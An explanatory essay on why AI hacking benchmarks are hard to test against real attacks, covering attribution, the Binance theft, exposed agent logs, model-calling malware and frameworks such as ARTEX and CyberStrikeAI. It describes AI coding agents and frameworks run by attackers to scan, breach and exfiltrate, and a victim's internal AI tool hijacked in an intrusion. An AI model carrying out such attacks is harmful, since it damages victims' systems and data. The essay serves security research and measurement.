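# Whether AI was used in a cyberattack: the missing data for testing AI hacking benchmarks

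## What would it take to test a cyber benchmark against real attacks?

A cyber benchmark is a fixed set of hacking tasks on which researchers score an AI model. The models are mostly large language models, like those behind ChatGPT, which can write computer code and run it when connected to a machine. AI companies and governments use the scores to predict how much a model could help someone break into other people's computers. Checking these predictions against real attacks is very hard, because investigators seldom learn which attacks used AI, which model the attackers had, or whether it made any difference. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI in their operations, but could not determine whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of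 attacks. According to the report, incident reports and similar sources "rarely allow for confident attribution", since a trend might come from AI or from something unrelated.

### What the scores are meant to forecast

Many benchmark tasks come from capture-the-flag contests, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program and retrieves a hidden piece of text, the flag. Cybench and NYU CTF Bench are collections of these puzzles, according to *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026). In CyberGym, the model gets a description of a known flaw and the program's source code, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. BountyBench, described in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), has 40 real flaws from bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses, and the model has to detect, exploit or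 patch them. Other benchmarks test security knowledge with questions and answers, though *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) cautions that these may not reflect what a more skilled attacker can do.

Companies use the puzzles to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold for dangerous capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one such threshold from a developer's safety policy: "material uplift" for a moderately skilled person, with roughly undergraduate knowledge of hacking, who wants to discover valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them. Uplift is how much better an attacker does with AI than the same attacker would do without it. The policy didn't define how much uplift counts as material.

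*Toward Quantitative Modeling* lays out the inferences needed to get from a puzzle score to uplift. It breaks an attack into steps, chooses the most relevant benchmark for each step, uses the hardest task a model has solved as a stand-in for its ability, and estimates how much that ability would raise the risk. It assumes that attackers make full use of the model's dangerous abilities. It has no benchmark for social engineering (tricking people into handing over access), which it lists as a limitation. This is a large limitation because many break-ins start with a deceived employee.

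A model will score too high if it saw the test material during training, and too low if its testers failed to draw out its full ability. Bengio and colleagues add that most evaluations test isolated skills rather than a whole attack, and that results on tasks with the source code available do not reliably carry over to targets whose code the attacker cannot see. They cite an AI system that placed in the top 3% of picoCTF 2025, a high-school-level contest, but solved nothing in PlaidCTF, a professional one. Later models have overtaken that system, but the example still shows that a good rank on one set of puzzles may not carry over even to another set of puzzles.

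### Predictive validity

The missing check is for predictive validity, meaning how well a test score forecasts a later outcome outside the test. The idea comes from psychological and educational testing, where people have long had to justify what they conclude from scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the same body of theory to AI benchmarks.

A university can test its entrance exam by comparing admitted students' scores with their grades a year later. If high scorers tend to earn high grades, the exam has predictive validity for grades. The check works because the scores come first, the grades are measured separately, and each student's score can be matched to their grades by name. Its well-known weakness is that the university never sees the grades that rejected applicants would have earned.

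Researchers have run this kind of check on AI benchmarks in other fields. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested whether the scores of 23 models from six families on four popular tests of common sense predicted their results on eight other tasks, such as recognising sarcasm or tracking what a character falsely believes. They controlled for model size and general ability, since a bigger model may be better at everything. They then tried to predict the results of each model family from the other five. The common-sense scores consistently predicted results on only a narrow subset of the tasks, and they predicted sarcasm recognition poorly.

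Gevers and Daelemans could run all 23 models on all eight tasks on their own computers, but nobody can run 23 models through sets of real attacks. A cyber benchmark's outcome data, meaning records of what happened in real attacks, have to come from attackers who chose their own models and victims and did not report back. Proper checks of benchmarks are rare even in easier fields. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which compares 56 benchmarks, starts from the observation that few, if any, AI benchmarks have been properly shown to measure the ability they name.

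### The facts needed for each attack

A test of a cyber benchmark would need a table with one row per attack and, at a minimum, these columns:

- Whether the attackers used AI. The established fact of the matter, as opposed to somebody's inference, is the ground truth.
- Which model, in which version, and with what software around it. A score belongs to a particular version, and Bengio and colleagues mention reports that third parties drew more hacking ability out of some models, by adding such software, than tests before release had found.
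- Which steps of the attack the AI did.
- What harm followed, in money, downtime, stolen records or whatever measure the forecast was about.
- What would have happened without AI.

The table has to include attacks that failed and attacks that used no AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's records list 42 successful intrusions in a year, 10 of which used AI. If attackers made 40 attempts with AI and 160 without, 25% of the AI attempts succeeded, compared with 20% of the others. If they instead made 100 attempts with AI and the same 160 without, only 10% of the AI attempts succeeded, half the rate of the others. The list of 42 successes is identical in both cases, so you can't tell from it whether attackers who used AI did better or worse than those who didn't. This is selection bias, which occurs when the recorded cases differ systematically from the unrecorded ones.

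Popularity causes a similar problem in comparisons between models. A cheap, mediocre model with many users could turn up in more attacks than an excellent one that few criminals can access or that refuses their requests. Raw counts of attacks per model would then make the benchmark look useless, or even backwards, when it had ranked the models' abilities correctly. So the table also needs the number of attempts made with each model.

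The last column is the hardest to fill, and complete records would not be enough. Attackers who use AI may be more or less skilled than those who don't, so a difference in success rates between the two groups does not measure uplift. For example, a novice who succeeds one time in ten with a model may have had no chance without it. Uplift is best measured with a controlled trial, in which one group attempts a task with the model and a comparable group attempts it without. But such a trial uses volunteers and a practice target, so, as with a benchmark, we would still need to know whether its results forecast harm.

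### Who did it, and whether AI did any of it

In security work, attribution means naming the person, group or state behind an attack. Attribution of AI use is a separate judgement about whether the attack used AI, for which steps, and with which model. Investigators can be confident about who carried out an attack without knowing what tools they used. Conversely, an AI company sometimes catches an account misusing its model but cannot tell who owns it.

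Recording only whether attackers used AI isn't enough either, because they can use it for anything from fixing the grammar in an email to running a break-in. Four levels of AI use cover most of that range.

| Level | What the attacker's AI does | What that looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | People write the emails and the code, and type the commands |
| 1 | Writes text or code | The attacker asks a model for a convincing email or a malicious program, then uses it by hand |
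| 2 | Runs some steps | A model searches the victim's network, say, while a person does the rest |
| 3 | Runs most of the attack | A person picks the target and steps in at a few decisions |

Bengio and colleagues describe real cases above level 0. Groups linked to states have used AI to write code for hacking tools (level 1). Security researchers have found experimental malware that contacts an AI service while running to get fresh code that helps it evade antivirus software (level 2). In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an intruder had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort of an intrusion, with people involved only at critical decision points, which is level 3 if the developer's estimate is right. That percentage measures labour, and the remaining 10–20% may well have decided whether the attack worked.

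The levels also help with the label "AI-enabled", which publishers define differently. Someone who starts counting at level 1 will report far more AI-enabled attacks from the same set of cases than someone who starts at level 3.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Within two days, the FBI blamed North Korea (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*) and tied the theft to a long-running campaign known as TraderTraitor. North Korea denied it.

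Constantin (2026), *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reports that nobody had confirmed any use of AI. The story came from Bloomberg, which had attributed the claim to security experts. They based their assessment on how complex and precise recent attacks had become. The table entry would therefore have to be "unknown", although someone working only from headlines would enter "yes".

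The case is awkward because AI, or something resembling it, appears at four points in the story, in a different sense each time.

Binance reported that in June an engineer on its wallet team tried to install a popular AI coding tool and downloaded malicious software instead (Greig, 2026, *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*). In this case, the hackers used AI as bait. Binance caught the infection and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned who worked with whom.

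In September a fake recruiter approached a second engineer and led him through a sham hiring process that ended with a malicious coding assignment. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, wondered whether AI had made the personal photos and videos that won the engineer's trust, and said that the report left this unclear. The form of the conversation is also uncertain. Landymore says the follow-up interview took place over text, while Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, mentions a video call with the supposed chief executive. The difference matters because a chatbot could have conducted a text interview, while a video call might have needed a faked face or a human accomplice.

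On 20 October the attackers used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves withdrawals.

The fourth point came after the theft, when the thieves moved the money through about 12,000 wallets, switching to a new one every 25 seconds. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that a co-founder of the blockchain analysis firm Elliptic called this laundering "on autopilot" but thought it was probably ordinary automation under human oversight, not the work of an AI agent. A script can also work quickly and without pause, so these traits alone don't show that AI was used.

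The only AI firmly on record as doing part of the attack is the victim's own internal tool. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, made this point in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026). He said the novelty was that the victim had AI, not that the attacker did. Everything else, he said, was classic technique that did not require a model.

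I think he is right about the distinction, and it affects how to count the case. Cybench and BountyBench measure the hacking skill of a model that the attacker directs. Binance's tool was useful to the thieves because it was inside the company, and its hacking skill may have been irrelevant. Bengio and colleagues likewise treat attacks on AI systems separately from attacks that use them. So the table needs another column for a victim's hijacked AI, with Binance marked "yes". Its level on the scale above remains unknown, which is different from zero. Recording the theft simply as an "AI attack" would attribute $6.3 billion of harm to an ability that nobody has shown the attackers used.

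Segal's second remark, that no step required a model, leaves open whether the thieves used one. It also applies to only one attack at a time. Binance said it had stopped 57 other attempts by North Korean hackers during 2026. If AI helped the group run more fake recruiters at once, the benefit would be in the number of attempts and wouldn't be visible in any single step of the successful one. Those 57 failures could supply rows the table usually lacks, if someone could fill in the other columns.

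Even the harm is hard to reduce to the headline figure. Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion by 3 November, and the company promised to cover all customer losses, so the size of the loss depends on whose losses one counts and when.

### Who holds which part of the record

For most attacks, the facts exist but are held by different people. In an invented example, a man decides to extort a furniture importer. He uses a false pretext to get a commercial chatbot to draft an email in the style of the importer's shipping agent, and a clerk opens it and types in her password. He then runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on his own computer to explore the company's network and pick out the customer files. He copies them, locks the originals and demands $400,000. He had also sent the email, with small changes, to 30 other firms, whose mail filters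 discarded it. Only he knows that the attack is level 2 on the scale.

The importer knows how much harm the attack did, including the days of lost orders, the cost of new computers and any ransom it paid. It also has the email, but can't tell who or what wrote it.

The victim hires an incident responder to investigate the intrusion and contain it. The responder collects the files and log entries that the attack left behind and works out what the attacker did and in what order. It is often unclear from these records whether the attacker used an AI model, and some attackers destroy evidence. Binance's chief executive said that the thieves there had a self-destruct mechanism that destroyed tools and traces as they went.

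The chatbot company has a prompt log, a record of what the man asked and what the model answered. The company knows exactly which model and version he used for the email, and when, to the minute. It doesn't know that the email worked, or on whom. Neither the company nor the open-weight model's developer has a record of his use of that model, because he ran it on his own machine.

The police have the importer's complaint, if it made one. They could get the prompt log with a legal order, but they would first need a reason to ask that company about that account. They would learn far more by seizing the man's computer, since it is the only place where the prompts to the second model might survive.

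The attacker knows which models he used and for what, and he knows about the 30 failures, but he has good reason to keep this to himself. Even he can't fill in the last column, which is what would have happened without the model. He may believe that he would never have found the customer files without it, or that it only saved him a weekend, but he is guessing like everyone else.

The text of the email could connect these records if the importer or the responder sent it to the right AI company and the company searched its logs. Otherwise, the attack is recorded as two unrelated entries. One is an extortion case that lists the loss but not the AI model used. The other is the chatbot company's record of an odd request for a shipping agent's email, which identifies the model but isn't linked to any loss. Neither entry can be compared with a benchmark score. The 30 failed attempts stay in 30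 spam folders until the filters delete them.

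## What traces of AI use do investigators find?

The responder who investigated the furniture importer had an email, some files and a set of log entries, none of which indicated that a model was used. In real cases, the evidence ranges from a record of the attacker's conversation with a model to an email whose only suspicious feature is its good grammar. The table lists the main kinds, from strongest to weakest.

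| Evidence | Where investigators find it | When it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt logs | The attacker's computer, or a server the attacker controls | The attacker secures the machine or deletes the logs |
| Prompts or model addresses inside malware | The victim's machines | The malware runs without calling a model |
| A known AI attack framework | A server that the victim's machines contacted | The attacker uses a private tool or hides the server |
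| Style of scripts and comments | Files left on the victim's machines | The attacker tidies or compiles the code |
| Speed and pattern of commands | The victim's activity logs | AI helped only with preparation, or the victim kept no logs |
| Polished phishing text | The victim's inbox | The attack began some other way |

### Prompt logs

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex let a model read files, write code and run commands on the user's computer, where they also save a log of each session. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes an attacker who hijacked a company's server and used it as a base for attacks on others. Someone at the company copied the attacker's working folder before cleaning the machine. The attacker had installed both agents on the server, so the folder held the full session logs, including the prompts,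 the tools the model had used and its written-out reasoning. Claude Code had driven most of the attacks.

A log like this establishes whether the attacker used AI, which product they used and which steps the model carried out. It often also shows whether a step worked, but it doesn't show how much the model added to what the attacker could have done without it.

Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network equipment maker Cisco, published a detailed study of such logs in August 2026. The logs came from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Cursor, a code editor with AI built in. Nick Biasini of Talos explained in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that Talos could get the logs because the attackers had exposed them online by mistake.

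Talos sorted what it found into three categories. In the first, attackers used AI as a software engineer. One operator who knew little about programming had a model build a tool that knocks websites offline by flooding them with traffic. The operator already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could send the traffic. Another ran a mass-mailing business that sent harmless-looking privacy notices to old addresses to learn which mailboxes still worked. He often told the model only "u do it" and left it to choose a method, make the changes and check the result.

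In the second category, criminals used AI to scale up their operations. A fraudster, probably Russian-speaking, built a chatbot to cheat cryptocurrency users out of their money. A Spanish speaker set up an agent with a persona, memory and standing instructions, and used it to probe small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. In at least one case the agent copied an app's database, which contained more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records.

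The third category was the search for vulnerabilities, where Talos often found it hard to tell criminals from security testers. One person, whose work looked legitimate, had an engagement through the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, with a list of permitted targets, and used a model to produce more than 40 findings. A Brazilian operator had a security company's report and worked partly on a test system, but he also tried passwords on a shared server that he had acknowledged did not belong to the target. Investigators can use a log to prove what a model did and still not know whether there was a crime.

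### What the logs leave out

The Talos logs record failed attempts, which incident reports almost never do. The Brazilian operator's model tried about 1.9 million passwords without a successful login. A Chinese-speaking operator's model carried out more than 4,200 actions over two long sessions. It found a way to watch recordings from live surveillance cameras, then tried and failed to take over a server with an exploit for the web server software NGINX. The targets may never have noticed the failed attempts.

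Even so, it is hard to turn the logs into a success rate. A French-speaking operator used AI to build a system that exploited React2Shell, a critical flaw in widely used web software, and collected passwords and source code from the sites it broke into. The target list had 9,180 entries, and the collected files came from 54 targets. But according to the operator's notes, the original list had 90 million web addresses, and a checkpoint file shows that the system had got past line 18 million of its list. The success rate is about 0.6% if an attempt means a serious try, and close to zero if it means a scan.

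In this case Talos recovered the operator's written instructions for the AI, along with the tools, logs and stolen data, but no conversation between the operator and the AI. The operator had instructed the AI to launch three to five research agents before coding. This is good evidence of how the operator meant to work, but weaker than a transcript of the work itself.

Finding AI agents alongside attack tools could mislead an investigator into assuming that the AI helped create or deploy the tools. In another case, a Turkish-speaking operator broke into file-sharing programs that still had default or weak passwords and used the computers to mine cryptocurrency. At the peak, 582 machines were mining for him, and payments reached his wallet. He had AI agents all over his servers, but the conversations that Talos recovered were about repairing logins and scheduling tasks, and did not directly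 connect the AI to the creation or deployment of the mining tools.

Logs also don't always show whether the model's output reached a victim. The mass-mailer had the model draft a four-message campaign to promote a mobile game, built around a political rivalry in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Talos could confirm that the model wrote the messages but not that anybody sent them.

### Skill and the Talos sample

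Talos concluded that attackers' existing skill largely determined what they achieved with AI. Novices made tools that technically worked but did little, and couldn't improve them. Skilled attackers built effective platforms for breaking into systems, or pipelines that found zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. According to Axios, novices struggled to get beyond making the tools that an attack would need.

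If this is right, a benchmark score can forecast only part of the harm, because it describes a model, and the result of an attack also depends on the person using that model. The mass-mailer complicates this. He knew how email providers judge senders, and the model supplied the programming skill he lacked. Talos thought that AI had significantly extended his reach. Yet the model spent a substantial share of the sessions repairing faults it had introduced, and a standard signature that proves an email's origin failed throughout the recorded period, until Gmail began to slow the messages down.

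The evidence for the skill finding is weaker than it sounds. Talos judged people's skill from the same files that showed their results, so a person whose project went badly would tend to look unskilled. Talos also did not measure how much AI helped, and skilled attackers may get more out of any tool.

The sample is also limited to people who left files exposed on the internet. It misses careful attackers, who are probably more skilled on average, and people who typed their questions into a chatbot in a web browser, which leaves no agent log to expose. Biasini's account implies that investigators will keep finding evidence only if attackers keep making mistakes, and a published study that explains where the logs are stored gives attackers a reason to be more careful.

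### Malware that calls a model

Some malware sends prompts to an AI model over the internet while it runs and acts on the text it gets back. To do this, the program must contain or fetch the model's address, the prompt and usually an access key. Analysts who take the program apart can read these.

The Ukrainian government's computer emergency team reported malware called LameHug, which investigators have tied to the Russian hacking group APT28. According to SecureWorld's *AI Is Now a Full-Lifecycle Weapon*, the malware gets its instructions from a cloud-hosted copy of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. This link to Qwen is the strongest evidence a responder is likely to find on the victim's side, because the responder can identify the model without access to the attacker's computer.

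The address in the malware proves that someone built it to request instructions from Qwen. To learn whether Qwen returned a response, and whether that response made any difference, investigators would also need records of the network traffic or of the commands that followed. Attackers can hide the address by sending the request through their own server.

Such malware appears to be rare. IBM X-Force's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* reported in early 2026 that it had been adopted only in isolated cases, either by well-resourced groups or as a proof of concept.

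In a variant of this method, attackers use the victim's own AI. Red Canary, a security company, describes malicious code in npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, that tried to use AI command-line tools already installed on the machines it reached. In such cases the prompt log may be on the victim's computer, because the agent saves its sessions on the machine where it runs. This case belongs in the same category as Binance's hijacked internal tool, and the model involved is better evidence of what the victim had installed than of what the attacker would have chosen.

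### ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI

An AI attack framework connects a model to hacking tools. The operator states a goal in ordinary language, and the framework divides it into tasks, runs the tools and uses their output to choose the next step. Developers generally present these frameworks as aids for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its systems and report the weaknesses.

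The abuse of ARTEX is the best documented. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, and criminals were using it by August. The developer withdrew it on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version remain available. The FBI says the results include the theft from South Korean financial institutions of personal information on about 67,000 people. Some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

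CyberStrikeAI works similarly. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) describes a web console from which the operator directs several agents, which adjust their settings and retry when a tool fails. Investigators can also use the console to identify the framework.

In December 2026, Microsoft researchers Maniath and Jasmin described a break-in at an unnamed internet provider (*Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems*). According to ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP's Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026), the provider's compromised machines were in contact with an internet address that was hosting a CyberStrikeAI console at the time. The operator later replaced the console with a modified copy of ARTEX called "Hounded". Microsoft concluded that AI had assisted parts of the attack but that the evidence did not establish full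 autonomy, so a person may have typed some of the commands.

A console doesn't reveal which model was behind it either. ARTEX has no model of its own and works with many, including Claude, GPT and DeepSeek. Investigators may be unable to identify the model even when they have the attacker's whole server. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports on three servers that attackers had left exposed and that the security company TrendAI analysed. One ran CyberStrikeAI with 44 agents and held reports on at least 19 organisations. The reports all had the same format, which helped TrendAI recognise them as the output of a platform rather than a person's notes. The models used on all three servers remained unknown.

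When investigators do identify models, which ones they find depends on where they look. Axios reported that the attackers in the Talos study used mostly closed models, which only their developers can run. The FBI found that Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, were the most common in attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX. These findings don't contradict each other, because Talos collected logs from coding tools made by American companies, while the FBI described users of a free framework that accepts almost any model. Neither sample shows which models attackers in general use, so testing a benchmark against only one of them would bias the results.

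The two sources also seem to disagree about how much AI helps novices. The FBI wrote that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations against several targets at once, whereas Talos found that novices got little out of AI. Both may be right, because a framework has a method built in and a bare coding agent doesn't, and because Talos published only weeks after ARTEX was released. Neither source measured uplift. Some ARTEX users were certainly not novices. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, and Onyx Sleet, a North Korean one, among those who used it to speed up work they were already doing.

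The FBI cited more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles visible on the internet in early November. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) counts 8,427 over a longer period, 7,596 of them first seen after the developer withdrew the tool. It notes that some belonged to researchers and professional testers, so console counts don't measure the number of attackers.

The extent of the harm is also uncertain. In one version of its alert, the FBI said that a compromise affecting customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup had "enabled access to" more than 2,250 further organisations' systems. The version that the local news site JC Post reproduced on 19 November, under the headline *FBI warning* (2026), has "attempted sign-ins" instead. If that wording is correct, the attackers may not have got into any of those systems.

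### Slopoly and the style of code

Responders without logs, prompts or a console can still read the code that the attacker left behind. IBM's X-Force team did this in early 2026, after a group it calls Hive0163 carried out a ransomware attack, which locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. The team found an unfamiliar script on an infected server and named it Slopoly. The script was a backdoor that let the attackers back into the machine. It reported to their server every 30 seconds and checked for new commands every 50 seconds.

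X-Force judged that a language model had probably written it, for several reasons:

- The code had extensive comments, careful logging and error handling, and accurately named variables. Criminals writing for themselves often skip all of these.
- It contained a "jitter" function that nothing used. Jitter varies the time between a backdoor's reports so that they're harder to spot. A leftover function might come from repeated rounds of asking a model for changes.
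- The comments described the script as "polymorphic", which means that it alters its own code to avoid detection. It could do nothing of the kind.

X-Force called the last of these a strong indicator. A model can easily attach an impressive label to a program that doesn't deserve it. But human programmers exaggerate too, and they might also write comments and leave a function unused. The signs are evidence only to the extent that they are more common in AI-written code than in human code, and nobody had a transcript to check the conclusion against. IBM therefore called the malware "likely AI-generated", but the OECD left out "likely" in the title of its database entry, *AI-Generated Slopoly Malware Used in Hive0163 Ransomware Attacks* (2026).

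Even if X-Force is right about the authorship, most of the row for this attack stays empty. The team could not determine which model the group used. It guessed that the model was a less advanced one because the script was mediocre, but a careless user might get a similar script from a good model. The team did not recover the program that generated the script, or any of the commands the attackers ran through the script.

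It is also unclear what Slopoly contributed. The attackers broke in by tricking someone into running a malicious command, then installed two backdoors they had used before. They added Slopoly late in the attack, and it kept access open for more than a week on a server they could already reach. X-Force suspected that the group was testing it in a real attack. IBM argues that AI lets criminals build such tools in a fraction of the time. That is plausible, but the investigators had only the finished script and could not tell how long it took to make. On the scale from the previous section, this is level 1 at most, and the ransom demand might have looked the same at level 0.

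Other analysts rely on similar signs. Ankura's *AI-Assisted Threat Actors Accelerate Active Directory and Cloud Attacks* describes an intrusion in June 2026 in which the attacker used an "apparently AI-generated" script to list the users and computers on a Windows network. Microsoft noticed emoji markers and chatty comments in the code of a group it calls Coral Sleet, according to VPNCentral's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage of the attack*.

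Finding these traces depends on having readable source code. Developers often compile a program before distributing it, which turns the source code into machine instructions and normally discards the comments. X-Force warned that AI-written malware would be much harder to spot in compiled form. An attacker can get most of the same protection by deleting the comments or asking the model to leave them out.

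### Speed and pattern of commands

If a model carries out part of an attack, the victim's records may show signs of it even when the code does not. The best example is the break-in at the internet provider, where the attackers were already searching subscriber records seven minutes after the first command that Microsoft recovered. Within 13 minutes of that command, they had placed remote-control scripts on three more servers. According to Decipher, several lines of work overlapped. When a direct connection to the outside failed, the attackers set up one of the provider's own servers as a relay within minutes.

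Speed alone is weak evidence of AI use, as the laundering of the Binance money showed. Quick adjustment to problems that nobody could have planned for is stronger evidence, because a script normally stops or repeats itself when something unexpected happens, while a person can adapt but needs time to read the error and think.

At the provider, a probe of an Oracle database service failed, and the attackers retried it with a packet offset of 28 bytes instead of 26 and a time limit of eight seconds instead of six. Decipher describes this as an "agentic loop", and it may well be one, but a script that stepped through a list of settings would leave the same two log entries. The relay is better evidence, because building it required finding another route through a particular network. Microsoft's timings start at the first command it recovered, so they leave out any hours or weeks of human preparation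 before that.

Microsoft found the same habits in seven other intrusions, whose victims included a government organisation, a retailer, a national rail operator and a university. Geller (2026), in *Attackers use AI to target Linux systems at key firms*, calls these intrusions "likely AI-enabled". The attackers labelled tasks and wrote commands in similar ways, and followed the same rhythm of trying, failing and fixing. ThreatRoundup notes that Microsoft could not tie the seven to one console, operator or campaign, and did not confirm that they involved CyberStrikeAI. The evidence for these seven is only the pattern of behaviour, without a console like the one in the provider's case.

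The FBI adds that ARTEX's activity is conspicuous in a victim's records. For instance, it tests stolen cloud credentials in checks that take less than a second and sends more than 500 requests to guess at hidden web pages. This may help a defender notice an attack, but conventional scanning tools are conspicuous too. CraftedSignal's *AI Agents Mimic Adversarial Behavior, Triggering Security Detections* (2026), drawing on work by the security company Sophos, reports that employees' own coding agents can set off the same alarms.

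### Phishing text

Fluent writing in a phishing email is the weakest evidence of AI use, even though clumsy spelling used to be a common warning sign. Plenty of criminals write well, others copy genuine company emails, and translation software was good enough before chatbots became popular. Only an accident would settle the matter, such as the sender leaving a chatbot's remark to its user in the message.

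In the Talos study, a model had built and was running nearly all of the mass-mailer's system, including the invisible images that showed him who had opened a message. His recipients got a short note with a subject line such as "Privacy Policy Update" and no sign that a model was involved.

### Help that never reaches the victim

Attackers mostly use AI before an attack reaches the victim's systems or after it has left them. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) lists uses that include researching exploits, writing phishing lures and fake job applicants' CVs and cover letters, debugging malware, and summarising data. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that AI saved attackers time on reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development.

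A victim's records contain only what touched the victim's systems. If an attacker asks a model to explain a newly published flaw, that conversation passes between the attacker's computer and the AI company, and the victim's log begins when the first malicious request arrives. If a model plans the attack, the victim can see only the order of the attacker's actions. If it translates an email, the victim receives only the finished text. When a model fixes a bug in a piece of malware, the broken version stays on the attacker's machine, and the victim receives a working version that a competent programmer could have written without AI. Attackers who use a model to summarize stolen documents do so after the theft, from copies, so the victim's systems don't record it.

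Even AI that operates inside the victim's network tends to use familiar methods. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, says that these frameworks change the speed and scale of attackers' work, but not their techniques or the flaws they exploit. Anthropic found the same in the largely automated espionage campaign it disrupted in November 2025. The attackers used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers do. The campaign stood out because an AI agent coordinated those techniques, so a responder who only listed them would have seen nothing unusual.

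One of the three servers that TrendAI analysed belonged to an experienced operator who had used AI only to develop tools and scripts. The Hacker News reports that he ran at least six campaigns between January and October 2026 against network equipment from Cisco, Citrix, F5 and Yamaha, using published flaws, management functions and passwords from configuration files. A responder at any of these victims would have found a skilled intruder exploiting a known weakness, and we know about the AI use because the operator left his server open.

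## How reliable is a judgement that an attack used AI?

Any responder who recorded those attacks as not involving AI would have misclassified them. Investigators can also make the opposite error, for instance by attributing a human programmer's tidy script to a model. The reliability of a label of AI use depends on how often investigators make each error and on how common AI is among the attacks they examine.

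### A thousand intrusions

Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators study 1,000 intrusions and the attackers used AI in 100 of them. The investigators' method correctly flags 60 of those 100 and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900.

| | Used AI | Did not use AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 855 | 895 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 60 of the 105 flags (57%) are right, even though the method catches 60% of the 100 AI attacks and wrongly flags only 5% of the other 900. There are nine times as many other attacks as AI attacks, so even a 5% false alarm rate produces 45 wrong flags. If the false alarm rate is 10%, there are 90 wrong flags, and 60 of 150 flags (40%) are right.

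Even with the same clue and the same analyst, a judgement that an attack used AI is less likely to be correct when fewer attackers use AI. If attackers had used AI in only 10 of the 1,000 intrusions, the original method would correctly flag 6 of those and wrongly flag about 50 others.

### Recovering the true share

If investigators knew both rates, they could work backwards from the number of flags to the true share of attacks that used AI. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for disease screening, where doctors have the same trouble with imperfect tests. The flagged share p consists of the AI attacks that the method catches plus the other attacks that it wrongly flags. With t for the true share, c for the catch rate and f for the false alarm rate:

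p = c × t + f × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

t = (p − f) / (c − f)

In the example, p is 0.105, c is 0.60 and f is 0.05, so t = 0.055 / 0.55 = 0.10, which is correct. With 90 wrong flags, p is 0.15 and f is 0.10, and the formula again gives 0.10.

Real investigators know p, but they have to guess c and f. Here is what the same 105 flags imply under different guesses.

| Guessed catch rate | Guessed false alarm rate | Implied true share |
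|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 10% |
| 60% | 2% | 15% |
| 60% | 10% | 1% |
| 30% | 5% | 22% |
| 30% | 2% | 30% |
| 60% | 12% | −3% |

The last row is impossible, so at least one of its guesses must be wrong. The other rows are possible, and they range from 1% to 30%. Even a perfect correction would fix only the total. It wouldn't identify which 45 of the 105 flags to remove, and testing a benchmark requires the right label on each attack.

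Measuring the catch rate on real intrusions requires cases where the truth is known from another source, which the session logs that Talos recovered could provide. Responders could examine the victims' machines without seeing the logs, then compare their verdicts with what the attackers had done. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The false alarm rate is harder to measure because it requires intrusions that certainly involved no AI. Even if an attacker's computer has no trace of a model, he may have asked a chatbot on his phone.

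A single pair of rates also would not fit all attacks. A method that spots rapid adjustment to errors might catch most attacks at level 3 of the earlier scale and almost none at level 1, so its overall catch rate would depend on the mix of attackers, which changes from year to year.

The security company Sophos argues in *AI Security 2026* (2026) that the true number of AI-assisted attacks is probably higher than any vendor can directly show, because AI help often leaves nothing in the victim's records. That inference is fair if vendors count only cases with direct evidence, where false alarms should be few. It fails for looser counts, where false alarms can outnumber missed attacks. In the example, the method missed 40 AI attacks but wrongly counted 45 other attacks as AI attacks, so its total was five too high.

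### Detectors of AI-written code

Error rates are easier to measure for judgements about code than for judgements about whole intrusions, because researchers can ask a model for a program and know who wrote it. Djire (2026), in *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, tested detectors on 18 programming problems, each with one human solution and one from each of seven AI systems, for a total of 18 human snippets and 126 AI ones.

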